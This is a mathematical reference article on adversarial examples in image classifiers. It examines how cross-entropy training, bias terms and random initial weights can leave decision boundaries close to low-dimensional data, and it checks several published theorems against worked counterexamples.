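# Low-dimensional training data, small margins, and projecting inputs onto a subspace as a defence against adversarial examples

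## Adversarial examples, margins and data that fill few dimensions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The change is often too faint for a person to see. A classifier here is any function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Neural networks, which compute their answer through layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step between them, can label ordinary images very accurately and still fail on adversarial ones. Researchers have known about this weakness since 2013.

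Researchers disagree about why the boundary between classes runs so close to ordinary inputs. One explanation is that images vary along only a small share of the directions in input space, so a classifier learns little about how to behave along the rest, and its boundary may pass very near the data. If that is right, one possible defence is to replace each input with the nearest point in the low-dimensional set that the data occupy before classifying it.

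### What counts as an attack

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines adversarial examples using an input's true label, which is roughly the one a person would give it, and the label the trained classifier gives it. An input x′ is an adversarial example to x if it is within a small distance of x and has the same true label, and the classifier labels x correctly but x′ incorrectly. This definition excludes changes that alter the true label, such as redrawing a 3 as an 8, and cases where the classifier already mislabels x.

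The distance between x and x′ is commonly measured in two ways, both based on the change δ = x′ − x. The ℓ2 size of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel at once by up to ε, so the Euclidean length of the change can be much larger than ε. With 784 pixels and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, that length can reach 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, whereas an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 limits it to 0.1.

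How strong a defence looks also depends on what the attacker knows. Some defences add a front end, a fixed processing step applied to every input before it reaches the classifier. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes semi-white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the classifier but not the front end, from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows both. A semi-white-box attacker may use most of the allowed perturbation on changes that the front end removes. The defence can therefore look strong because the attack was not designed to get past it, and only the white-box result shows how well it works once its design is public.

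### Distance to a linear boundary

The simplest classifier computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant b called the bias, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign. Its decision boundary is the flat set where w·x + b = 0.

To reach the boundary, the change δ must cancel the output exactly: w·δ = −(w·x + b). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps what a change of given Euclidean length can do, since |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖δ‖. The shortest δ that reaches the boundary therefore has length

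|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

and it points straight along w, towards the boundary. Under the ℓ∞ ruler the attacker does best by moving every coordinate by the full budget, each in the direction that its weight's sign dictates. That shifts the output by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so the distance becomes

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the point x = (2, 1). The output is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. Since ‖w‖ = 5, the ℓ2 distance is 1, and the shortest route leads to (1.4, 0.2). Since ‖w‖₁ = 7, the ℓ∞ distance is 5/7, or about 0.71: lower both coordinates by that much and the output is again zero. (Strictly, the attacker needs a hair more than this to cross over.)

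The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are similar in two dimensions but can differ greatly when there are many inputs. For example, if all 784 weights equal 1 and the output is 28, then ‖w‖ = 28 and the ℓ2 distance is 1, but ‖w‖₁ = 784 and the ℓ∞ distance is only 1/28, or about 0.036 per pixel. The ℓ∞ distance is so small because tiny changes to all the pixels push the output in the same direction and add up to a large change.

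Much of this carries over to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space. Petersen and Zech show that the ℓ2 formula holds inside one region, with the network's output in place of w·x + b and the gradient of that output in place of w. This requires the decision boundary to lie within the same region as x. When it does, an attacker needs only a small change if the output is small or the gradient is large.

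Petersen and Zech prove that, when the classifier and the true labelling are both linear, an adversarial example to x exists whenever x lies farther from the true boundary than from the learned one. A short distance to the learned boundary is a problem when that boundary is much closer than it had to be, but not in itself, since some inputs really do lie near the line between two classes.

### The margin, and what training does to it

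The margin of a classifier is the distance in input space from its decision boundary to the nearest training point. A dataset is linearly separable if some linear classifier labels every training point correctly, and when one does there are usually infinitely many others. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) picks the one with the largest margin. Give each training point xᵢ a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was, so one may choose the scale at which the nearest point has y(w·x + b) = 1. At that scale the margin is 1/‖w‖, and making it large means making ‖w‖ small:

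minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

The resulting margin is the best margin, γ. For a positive point at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0), the solution is w = (1, 0) and b = 0, with γ = 1. The weight on the vertical coordinate is zero because any other value would lengthen w without helping to separate the points.

The output margin is a different quantity, the smallest value of y(w·x + b) over the training set. Doubling w and b doubles it but does not move the boundary. Papers on neural networks often call the output margin "the margin" too.

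People who train neural networks seldom solve the SVM problem. They minimise the cross-entropy loss, which with two classes is the logistic loss. For a point with q = y(w·x + b), the loss is log(1 + e^(−q)). A point on the boundary costs 0.69, a point on the wrong side with q = −2 costs 2.13, and a point safely on the right side with q = 5 costs 0.007. The cost never reaches zero. Gradient descent lowers the total in small steps, each time changing the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With no bias term, one step is

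w ← w + η Σ yᵢxᵢ / (1 + e^(qᵢ)),

where η is the step size. Points with large q hardly count: a point with q = 5 pulls on the weights about 147 times as hard as one with q = 10. Late in training, the points nearest the boundary do nearly all the work.

Nothing in this procedure mentions a margin. Yet Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it finds one. On linearly separable data, with a small enough step size and from any starting weights, gradient descent on the logistic loss of a classifier w·x drives the length of w to infinity, while the direction of w converges to that of the solution of

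minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the SVM problem without b. The limit is the maximum-margin separator among those whose boundary passes through the origin.

Three qualifications to the theorem matter later. First, convergence is extremely slow. On almost every dataset the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so squaring the number of steps only halves it. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so a real training run may stop far from the limit with a loss that looks negligible. Second, the result is specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam, a popular alternative, behave differently. Third, a bias is usually included by appending a constant input of 1 to every x and treating b as one more weight. The theorem then applies to the enlarged inputs, so gradient descent converges towards the boundary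 that minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the SVM on the original inputs minimises ‖w‖² alone. The extra b² can lead to a different boundary.

### Subspaces, projection and principal components

The input space has d dimensions, one for each input variable. A linear subspace of dimension k is a flat set through the origin, such as a line when k = 1 or a plane when k = 2. An affine subspace is a shifted linear subspace, so it need not contain the origin, and its offset distance D is its distance from the origin. In two dimensions, the horizontal axis is a linear subspace, and the horizontal line at height 3 is an affine subspace with D = 3. The data subspace is the flat set that contains the training data, or nearly does. The ℓ = d − k off-subspace directions are perpendicular to it, and the training data vary little or not at all along them.

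Projection replaces a point with the nearest point in a subspace. For a linear subspace, this means multiplying by the matrix P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. For example, projecting (2, 1) onto the horizontal axis gives (2, 0). Projecting a second time changes nothing. For an affine subspace, one subtracts a point in the subspace, projects onto the parallel linear subspace, and adds the point back.

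The data subspace of a set of photographs is unknown and has to be estimated, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the dataset varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the procedure for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training image of 28 × 28 grey pixels becomes a row of 784 numbers, and the 60,000 rows form a matrix. After centring the data, one computes the matrix's singular value decomposition, whose right singular vectors are the principal components. Centring is optional, and *Maximum Margin Principal Components* (2017) describes it as common practice but also presents PCA without it, as a purely linear compression. PCA with centring gives an affine subspace through the mean image instead of a linear subspace.

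In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) ran PCA on all of MNIST and all of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and counted the components needed to explain a given share of the variance.

| Dataset | Inputs per image | Components for 90% of variance | Components for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
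| MNIST | 784 | 86 (11% of inputs) | 153 (20%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 (3.2%) | 216 (7.0%) |

A separate analysis of MNIST, *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026), is consistent with these counts. It finds that the first 10 components account for about half the variance and the first 50 for more than 80%, which it attributes to strong correlations between pixel intensities.

By definition, though, a data subspace only nearly contains the data. At the 95% mark for CIFAR-10, 2,856 directions are left over, and the images still vary slightly along them. A theorem that assumes the data lie exactly in a subspace describes an idealisation of these datasets.

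### Variance is not class information

The table shows that 98 numbers capture nine tenths of the variance in CIFAR-10 photographs, but that variance isn't necessarily what distinguishes the classes. PCA doesn't use the labels, and *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems* (2025) points out that PCA's output may be of little use if the directions that separate the classes aren't the ones with the most variance.

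Projecting data onto its direction of highest variance can make two classes indistinguishable. For example, a dataset might have two positive points at (10, 0.5) and (−10, 0.5) and two negative points at (10, −0.5) and (−10, −0.5). The horizontal direction holds 99.75% of the variance, but projecting onto it puts each positive point on top of a negative one.

Real photographs somewhat resemble this case. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained and tested a network on projected images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. It reached 45% test accuracy using the top components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% using the bottom components, which held 20%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the two sets overlap.) The exception was images without backgrounds, where the high-variance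 directions worked well for classification. Backgrounds, finer class distinctions and higher resolution all increased the mismatch between a direction's variance and its usefulness for classification.

Handwriting gives the opposite result. *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2026) adapted the same test to reading handwritten lines, using six benchmarks in five languages. A model trained on the top components did nearly as well as one trained on the full images, while a model trained on the bottom components got almost everything wrong, however much variance it received. This is because the strokes, which the model has to read, are also what varies most in the images.

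A projection defence that drops low-variance directions probably loses little accuracy on MNIST, whose images are dark strokes on a blank background, but it could lose a good deal on photographs. Success on digits is therefore weak evidence that the defence will work on other kinds of data.

### The claim under examination

When data fill few dimensions, a classifier can label every point correctly even though its boundary lies needlessly close to them. In the earlier example, with the positive point at (1, 0) and the negative one at (−1, 0), the weights (0.1, 1) with no bias label both points correctly. But each point lies only about 0.1 from the boundary, while the best margin is 1. An attacker can change the positive point's predicted label by pushing it a short distance almost straight down, off the line that holds the data. Petersen and Zech build a similar example in any number of dimensions,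 in which the classifier correctly labels every point the data distribution can produce, but each has an adversarial example nearby.

But training won't necessarily produce a bad boundary just because the data allow one. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that, on these two points, gradient descent eventually turns the weights towards (1, 0), the best direction available. To explain adversarial examples by low dimension, one must also identify what tilts the boundary and what keeps it tilted.

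Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, argued that when the training data lie in an affine subspace, minimising the cross-entropy loss by gradient descent can give a margin far below the best possible, and that this becomes more likely as the dimension of the subspace falls relative to that of the input space. They wrote that their observation "confirms the results of" Marzi and colleagues, who, they said, had shown that a neural network resists attack better when its inputs are first projected onto a low-dimensional subspace. The two results match less closely than this suggests. Marzi and colleagues tested a linear SVM on pairs of MNIST digits, with a front end whose subspace changes from image to image, so their experiment involved neither a neural network nor the cross-entropy loss that Nar and colleagues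 blame.

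## How cross-entropy loss can place the boundary too close to the data

On the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest possible margin, which is 1. If both points are shifted by the same amount, to (11, 1) and (9, 1), the largest possible margin is still 1, because the points are as far apart as before. But gradient descent now approaches a boundary with a margin of about 0.2, because of the bias b. Nar and colleagues based their account of adversarial examples on this effect and linked it to the low dimension of the training data. The effect is real, but its link to dimension is much weaker than they claimed.

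### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a linear classifier w·x + b trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The two classes are linearly separable, and all the training points lie in an affine subspace. Let r₁, r₂, … be perpendicular unit vectors along the off-subspace directions. The data do not vary along these directions, so every training point x, whatever its class, has the same coordinate rₖ·x = Δₖ along rₖ. By Pythagoras, the squares of these coordinates add up to the square of the offset distance, D² = ΣΔₖ².

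Write w̄·x + B = 0 for the boundary that training approaches, and scale w̄ and B so that the lowest output on a positive point exceeds the highest output on a negative point by 2. (Normally this puts the nearest point of each class at an output of exactly +1 or −1.) Theorem 1 of Nar and colleagues then states that

margin ≤ 1 / √(1/γ² + B²D²).

If BD = 0, the right-hand side is γ, which is already the largest margin any classifier can achieve, so the theorem adds nothing. If |B|D is much larger than 1/γ, the margin is at most about 1/(|B|D), however far apart the classes are.

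The proof starts from the problem that gradient descent solves in the limit when b counts as one more weight, on a constant input of 1:

minimise ‖w‖² + b² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

At this scale the margin is 1/‖w‖ and does not depend on b. Minimising ‖w‖² + b² favours a solution with a longer w, and therefore a smaller margin, whenever that solution reduces b² by more than it increases ‖w‖².

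Next comes a standard fact about such minimisation problems. At the minimum, the weights are a sum of training points, w̄ = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and only the support vectors, the points with an output of exactly ±1, have αᵢ above zero. The bias obeys the same rule with the constant input 1 in place of xᵢ, so B = Σαᵢyᵢ. The component of w̄ along an off-subspace direction is therefore

w̄·rₖ = Σαᵢyᵢ(rₖ·xᵢ) = Δₖ Σαᵢyᵢ = BΔₖ,

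and the whole weight vector is w̄ = u + BΣΔₖrₖ, where u is perpendicular to every rₖ.

Only u helps to separate the classes, because the difference between a positive point x and a negative point x′ has no component along any rₖ. Hence u·(x − x′) = w̄·(x − x′) ≥ 2, so with a suitable bias, u alone separates the data with a margin of at least 1/‖u‖. No separator has a margin above γ, so ‖u‖ ≥ 1/γ. The two parts of w̄ are perpendicular, so ‖w̄‖² = ‖u‖² + B²D² ≥ 1/γ² + B²D². The margin is 1/‖w̄‖, which is therefore at most 1/√(1/γ² + B²D²).

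On the training points, the off-subspace part of w̄ always contributes the same amount, BD², so it works as a second bias. Suppose the classifier needs a constant c in its output. Putting all of it into b adds c² to the squared norm of the parameters. Splitting it between b and a weight v along the offset, with Dv + b = c, can reduce this to c²/(1 + D²), so the minimum-norm solution puts some weight off the subspace. The training points do not vary along the offset direction, but an attacker can move an input that way, which changes the output by |B|D per unit of distance.

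### Two points, worked through

The example that follows, and every calculation below that names no source, is this reference's own. Put the positive point at (a + 1, D) and the negative one at (a − 1, D). The data subspace is the horizontal line at height D, and the best boundary is the vertical line x₁ = a, with γ = 1. The constraints are

(a + 1)w₁ + Dw₂ + b ≥ 1 and (a − 1)w₁ + Dw₂ + b ≤ −1.

Subtracting one from the other gives w₁ ≥ 1. At w₁ = 1 both hold only if Dw₂ + b = −a, and a larger w₁ raises the total cost. The smallest w₂² + b² that meets this condition has w₂ and b in the ratio D to 1:

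B = −a/(1 + D²), w₂ = BD = −aD/(1 + D²).

The margin is therefore

1 / √(1 + a²D²/(1 + D²)²),

which is exactly the theorem's bound. With a = 10 the numbers are as follows.

| Offset distance D | Bias B | Off-subspace weight BD | Margin (best possible: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −9.90 | −0.99 | 0.71 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −0.099 | −0.99 | 0.71 |
| 100 | −0.001 | −0.10 | 0.995 |

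At D = 1 the boundary is x₁ − 5x₂ − 5 = 0. It still crosses the data line at x₁ = 10, midway between the points, but at a very shallow angle. The smallest perturbation that takes (11, 1) to the boundary moves it to about (10.96, 1.19), in a direction nearly perpendicular to the data line. An attacker confined to the line would have to move the point a distance of 1.

### Whether fewer data dimensions mean a smaller margin

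In Remark 1, Nar and colleagues link the margin to the dimension of the data subspace. As that dimension falls, there are more off-subspace directions, so ΣΔₖ² has more terms and can become much larger than 1/γ². This would make a poor margin more likely.

B shrinks in magnitude as D grows, from −10 to −0.001 in the table, so the reasoning above is wrong to hold it fixed. Training sets B, and a larger D makes the off-subspace weight a more efficient substitute for B. The product |B|D, which harms the margin, rises until D = 1 and then falls, taking the same value at D and 1/D. The worst margin over all D is 2/√(4 + a²), or 0.196 when a = 10.

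The same numbers can be restated in terms of dimensions. If the two points stay 2 apart along one coordinate and both have the value 0.1 in each of ℓ further coordinates, then D = 0.1√ℓ. The margin is 0.71 with one further coordinate and falls to 0.20 with a hundred, as the remark predicts. But it rises back to 0.71 with ten thousand and to 0.995 with a million, even though each increase in ℓ lowers the dimension of the data relative to the input space.

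The number of directions has no effect of its own either. If we rotate the axes so that r₁ points from the origin straight to the data subspace, then Δ₁ = D and every other Δₖ is zero. Adding a thousand pixels that are black in every training image changes neither D nor anything else in the theorem.

How far does this depend on having only two points? Not much. For any separable data in an affine subspace, the bias and the off-subspace weight together supply a constant c = B(1 + D²), at a cost of c²/(1 + D²). So gradient descent in effect solves a problem inside the subspace:

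minimise ‖u‖² + c²/(1 + D²) subject to yᵢ(u·xᵢ + c) ≥ 1 for every i.

Let h be the distance, measured within the data subspace, from the subspace's nearest point to the origin to the best boundary. In the two-point example h is a. The SVM's own solution has ‖u‖ = 1/γ and |c| = h/γ, and it meets the constraints, so the minimum cannot cost more than that solution does. This puts a floor under the margin:

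γ / √(1 + h²/(1 + D²)) ≤ margin ≤ γ.

As D grows with h fixed, the lower bound on the margin rises towards γ, so a subspace far from the origin is harmless unless the best boundary is also far from the origin in a direction along the subspace. The margin can be very poor only if h is large compared with √(1 + D²), and that depends on where the origin lies. Remark 1 needs a further premise about how h and D tend to vary with the dimension of real data, and Nar and colleagues don't give one.

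### Moving the origin to the mean

People who train classifiers often subtract the mean training point from every input. In the two-point example, this moves the points back to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and increases the margin from 0.20 to 1. There are still two inputs, and the data still fill only one dimension. Subtracting the same vector from every later input as well preserves all distances, so the larger margin is not a result of rescaling.

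The mean of points in an affine subspace lies in that subspace, so the subspace always contains the origin after centring. Then D = 0, every Δₖ is zero, and the off-subspace component BΔₖ vanishes. Centring therefore removes the mechanism of Theorem 1 without removing any input dimensions.

It does not guarantee the best margin, because the penalty on the bias remains. With D = 0, the problem inside the subspace is to minimise ‖u‖² + c². If the best boundary passes through the mean, the SVM solution has c = 0 and minimises both terms, so gradient descent finds it. If the best boundary does not pass through the mean, tilting it within the subspace may reduce c² by more than it increases ‖u‖².

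In a follow-up paper, *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, two of the same researchers, Nar and Sastry (2019), argue that removing the mean from the data cannot be relied on. They restate the theorem so that only the support vectors, not the whole training set, have to lie in an affine subspace. The other points stop influencing the weights late in training, so the result depends on where the support vectors are. A dataset can have a mean of zero while its support vectors are far from the origin, and nobody knows which points are the support vectors until training is over.

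An example with three points supports this. The positive point is at (11, 1), and the negative points are at (9, 1) and (−20, −2). The best boundary is still x₁ = 10, with γ = 1. Gradient descent approaches w = (1, −5) and B = −5, which gives a margin of 0.20. The third point does not affect this result because its output, −15, is far below the required −1. Centring the data does not help either, because their mean is already zero.

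The three points, however, fill the plane, so there are no off-subspace directions, yet the margin is a fifth of what it could be. Any m points lie in an affine subspace of dimension m − 1 or less, so a handful of support vectors will always lie in a low-dimensional one, no matter how many dimensions the whole dataset fills. Once the theorem depends only on the support vectors, it explains some poor margins quite well, but it no longer gives low-dimensional data a special role.

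The restated theorem also has a gap in its proof. Nar and Sastry apply the inequality u·(x − x′) ≥ 2 to every pair of opposite points, but they can safely drop the off-subspace part of w̄ only for pairs that lie in the subspace. With a positive point at (11, 1) and negatives at (9, 1) and (12, 5), gradient descent again approaches w = (1, −5) and B = −5, and the margin is 0.196. The best margin for the three points is 0.8, so the stated upper bound is 0.194, which the true margin slightly exceeds. The true margin can never exceed the stated bound by more than a factor of √2, and the theorem becomes correct if γ is the best margin on the support vectors alone.

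### Making the bias cheaper

Nar and Sastry overstate the problem, even for linear classifiers, when they call a poor margin "unavoidable" with cross-entropy on low-dimensional data. The two centred points are a counterexample, and when centring fails, letting the bias learn faster than the other weights can fix the margin.

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, give the limit of gradient descent when the weights have step size η and the biases have step size η′. For two or more classes, this limit minimises the total squared weight plus ρ‖b‖², where ρ depends on the ratio of the step sizes. They define ρ as (η/η′)², but a change of variable gives η/η′. If the constant input is s instead of 1 and b = sβ, a step of size η on β moves b by ηs² times the slope of the loss in b, so the bias has an effective step size of η′ = ηs².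 The penalty β² then equals b²/s², which is b²η/η′. The two formulas agree when the step sizes are equal, and in both, increasing η′ relative to η weakens the penalty on the bias.

In the two-point example, a penalty of ρb² changes the off-subspace weight to −aρD/(1 + ρD²). With a = 10, D = 1 and a bias that learns a hundred times as fast (ρ = 0.01), the weight changes from −5 to −0.099 and the margin rises from 0.20 to 0.995. The result is the same for the three points whose mean is zero. This method doesn't require knowing the support vectors in advance. Using a constant input of 10 instead of 1 has the same effect. Training is slower, however, because the convergence theorem requires a smaller step size when the inputs, including the constant, are larger.

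The same reasoning shows that the special distance D = 1 is arbitrary, because it comes from the constant input, which happens to be 1. If someone stores the same images with brightness values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, then a, D and γ all grow 255-fold while the constant stays at 1. For the points (11, 1) and (9, 1), that lowers the margin from a fifth of the best possible to a tenth. A classifier with no bias would also get a tenth, since its boundary must pass through the origin and its margin is 1/√(1 + a²/D²). That formula rises steadily with D, the opposite of what Remark 1 suggests.

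Some of the confusion in this area comes from the term "maximum margin". Nar and Sastry complain that researchers use it for the SVM without a bias, or with the bias folded into an enlarged input, although neither solution need have the largest margin in the original space. They add that Soudry and colleagues never mention the difference, but the revised version of that paper writes out the problem with and without the b² term and states that the version with it is not the SVM. Mor and Carmon still call the solution with the penalty on the bias the standard maximum margin separator. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) studies a linear classifier with no bias term, so its maximum margin is the largest among boundaries through the origin. None of these results is wrong, but a reader who takes "maximum margin" to mean the largest margin in the original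 space will conclude that cross-entropy training gives the best protection a linear classifier can have, which is often untrue.

### Data that lie only near a subspace

Real images never lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace. Corollary 1 of Nar and colleagues is meant to cover data that are merely near one. It replaces the equalities rₖ·x = Δₖ by inequalities:

rₖ·x ≥ Δₖ for every positive x, and rₖ·x ≤ Δₖ for every negative x.

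Under this condition, they claim, the margin is at most 1/√(B²ΣΔₖ²). The comparison with γ is gone, as they acknowledge.

The condition requires that, along every direction rₖ, all the positive points lie on one side of Δₖ and all the negative points lie on the other. It doesn't limit how far the points can be from the subspace. Even slight scatter violates it if both classes have points on both sides of Δₖ. When PCA keeps 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, it leaves out 2,856 directions. For the corollary to apply with that subspace, each of those directions would have to separate the two classes almost perfectly by itself, which is very implausible for the directions along which the images vary least.

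The proof also has a problem in its last step. The same argument as before gives w̄·rₖ ≥ BΔₖ, and the proof then squares both sides, which is guaranteed to preserve the inequality only if BΔₖ ≥ 0. Nar and colleagues make B positive by mirroring all the points through the origin when it is negative, but this also reverses the sign of Δₖ, so the sign of BΔₖ stays the same. The corollary can fail even in one dimension. With a positive point at 3 and a negative point at 1, its condition holds for Δ = 2. Gradient descent approaches w = 1 and B = −2, which gives a margin of 1, above the corollary's upper bound of 1/4. The corollary does hold if BΔₖ ≥ 0 for every k. Nar and Sastry repeat it for support vectors, with the same last step.

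In the two-point example, the margin depends strongly on the direction of a small departure from the subspace. With the points at (11, 1) and (9, 1), the margin was 0.20. Raising the positive point and lowering the negative one by 0.1, to (11, 1.1) and (9, 0.9), increases the margin to 1.005, which is the best possible. The line through the two points now passes through the origin, so its offset distance is zero. The corollary's condition holds here with Δ = 1, but its bound is 0.1, which is wrong by a factor of ten. The opposite change, to (11, 0.9) and (9, 1.1), gives a margin of 0.25. In this case BΔ is positive when r points downwards, and the bound of 0.51 is correct but loose.

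Even so, as Nar and colleagues note alongside the corollary, shifting every training point by the same vector can change the margin that cross-entropy training produces, although it does not change how separable the classes are. Such a shift does not change the SVM's margin.

### Networks, and training that stops early

Theorem 1 covers only linear classifiers. For neural networks, Nar and colleagues apply it to the features in the second-to-last layer, but a small margin there does not necessarily mean a small margin in the input space.

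Nar and Sastry tested the role of the loss more directly. They trained a small two-layer network on two-dimensional toy data, once with cross-entropy and once with squared error, which penalises the squared difference between the output and a target value. With everything else kept the same, cross-entropy gave the smaller margin from all six random starts. The difference was weaker with photographs. They trained a four-layer network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10 and measured how much an attacker had to change each image. Neither loss gave unseen test images a large margin, so replacing cross-entropy with squared error was not enough to move the boundary far from them.

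The theorem describes a limit that gradient descent approaches so slowly that people stop training long before reaching it. The boundary might therefore tilt less in practice than it would at the limit, and the theorem might not matter for real training runs.

In the two-point example, neither stopping early nor training for longer removes the tilt. All the training points have the same coordinate Δₖ along rₖ, so each step of gradient descent changes w·rₖ by Δₖ times as much as it changes b. If the weights and bias start at zero, then w·rₖ = Δₖb after every step. For the points (11, 1) and (9, 1), this means w₂ = b throughout training. Once the classifier labels both points correctly, w₂ must be between −4.5 and −5.5 times w₁, so the margin never exceeds 0.196.

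If the weights start anywhere else, the difference w·rₖ − Δₖb keeps its starting value throughout training. It becomes negligible in the limit only because the rest of the weight vector grows without bound. That growth is very slow. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in 2018, its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), while the length of the weights they tracked only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The starting values can therefore still matter a great deal in any practical training run.

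## Weights that training never changes

When the data subspace passes through the origin, the bias effect disappears, and gradient descent neither adds nor removes weight in the off-subspace directions. Networks start from random weights, which have a component off the subspace, so that component remains unchanged after training.

### A linear classifier with a random start

Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to w, so if the inputs lie in a linear subspace, w never changes in directions orthogonal to that subspace.

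Take a positive point at (10, 0) and a negative one at (−10, 0), so that the best margin γ is 10. Start a classifier without a bias at w = (0, 1). Training raises the first weight and leaves the second at 1. Once the output on the positive point has reached q, the first weight is q/10 and the margin is

q / √(q²/100 + 1).

At q = 5 the loss is very small, but the margin is only 4.5. Reaching q = 10, where the margin is 7.1, takes about 145 times as much training. The margin eventually approaches 10, as the theorem of Soudry and colleagues requires. Until then, it can't exceed the output margin divided by the length of the off-subspace weights, however far apart the classes are.

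A linear classifier can avoid the problem by starting at w = 0, but a network can't, because neurons that start with identical weights receive identical updates and keep computing the same function.

The result also applies, with one exception, to data in an affine subspace. An affine subspace of dimension k lies inside a linear subspace of dimension k + 1, so the starting weights persist along all but one of the off-subspace directions. The exception is the direction from the origin to the subspace, where the bias effect operates. Subtracting the mean from the data removes the bias effect but not the starting weights.

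The argument holds for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum, because these methods change the weights only by adding multiples of training inputs. It fails for Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately. If the data lie on the line through the origin and (2, 1), for example, Adam's first step is in the direction (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which is off the line.

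### The same effect in a two-layer network

Melamed and colleagues studied a ReLU network with m hidden neurons,

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0),

whose sign gives the predicted class. The training data lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ, in any number and any arrangement. Each entry of wᵢ starts as a random Gaussian number with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Each uᵢ is +1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed, so training changes only the first layer. There are no biases.

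A neuron is active on a training input x if wᵢ·x is not negative. The derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of x if the neuron is active and zero if it is inactive. Every update to wᵢ therefore lies in the data subspace, and the part of wᵢ orthogonal to that subspace, written ŵᵢ, keeps its starting value.

At a point x₀ in the subspace, the off-subspace part of the network's gradient is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active neurons. The ŵᵢ are still independent random vectors, because they affected neither the training nor which neurons are active on x₀. With n active neurons, the expected squared length of their sum is nℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues proved that the length is at least

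√(nℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For MNIST reduced to 32 dimensions, d = 784 and ℓ = 752. If half the neurons are active, the bound is 0.49, and a typical value is 0.69.

The dimension of the data has a fairly small effect on the bound here. If the data filled 392 dimensions, half of the input space, the bound would still be 0.35. Reducing the dimension from 392 to 32 raises the bound by only 39%.

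Fixing the output weights simplifies the proof, but the off-subspace part of the first layer's starting weights would persist even if the output weights were trained. In a fully connected network of any depth, updates to the first layer's weights are combinations of training inputs, so they stay in the subspace. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's weighted sums, the off-subspace part of the input gradient has a length of about ‖g‖√(ℓ/d), even when every layer trains.

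Convolutional networks, by contrast, slide small filters across the image, so each update to a filter is a sum of image patches. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and patches of photographs probably vary in all 27 directions, even if whole photographs vary in only a few of their 3,072. If they do, no first-layer weights stay frozen. Melamed and colleagues left convolutional networks to future work.

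### One direction for every input

A large gradient at x₀ doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example is nearby, since neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved a separate result about one particular perturbation. For an input with a positive output, it points along

Σ ŵᵢ (over neurons with uᵢ < 0) − Σ ŵᵢ (over neurons with uᵢ > 0),

and for an input with a negative output it points the opposite way. On a positive input, this perturbation raises the weighted sum of every neuron that lowers the output, and lowers the weighted sum of every neuron that raises it.

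The proof uses the fact that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Moving the input along this direction changes each neuron's weighted sum mainly through the neuron's own term, which is proportional to ‖ŵᵢ‖² ≈ ℓ/d. The other neurons together contribute only about √(ℓm)/d, which is smaller if ℓ is well above m.

The perturbation flips the sign of the output, and its length is at most

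8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/a) · √(d/ℓ),

where a is the number of active neurons whose uᵢ has the opposite sign to N(x₀). These are the only neurons that the proof can count on. Apart from its sign, the direction does not depend on x₀, so the same one works across the whole subspace, including on inputs that were never in the training set.

The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d). With d = 784 and ℓ = 752, the right-hand side is 567 for three hidden neurons and 906 for four, so the theorem covers networks with at most three. Melamed and colleagues call this a technical limitation of their proof.

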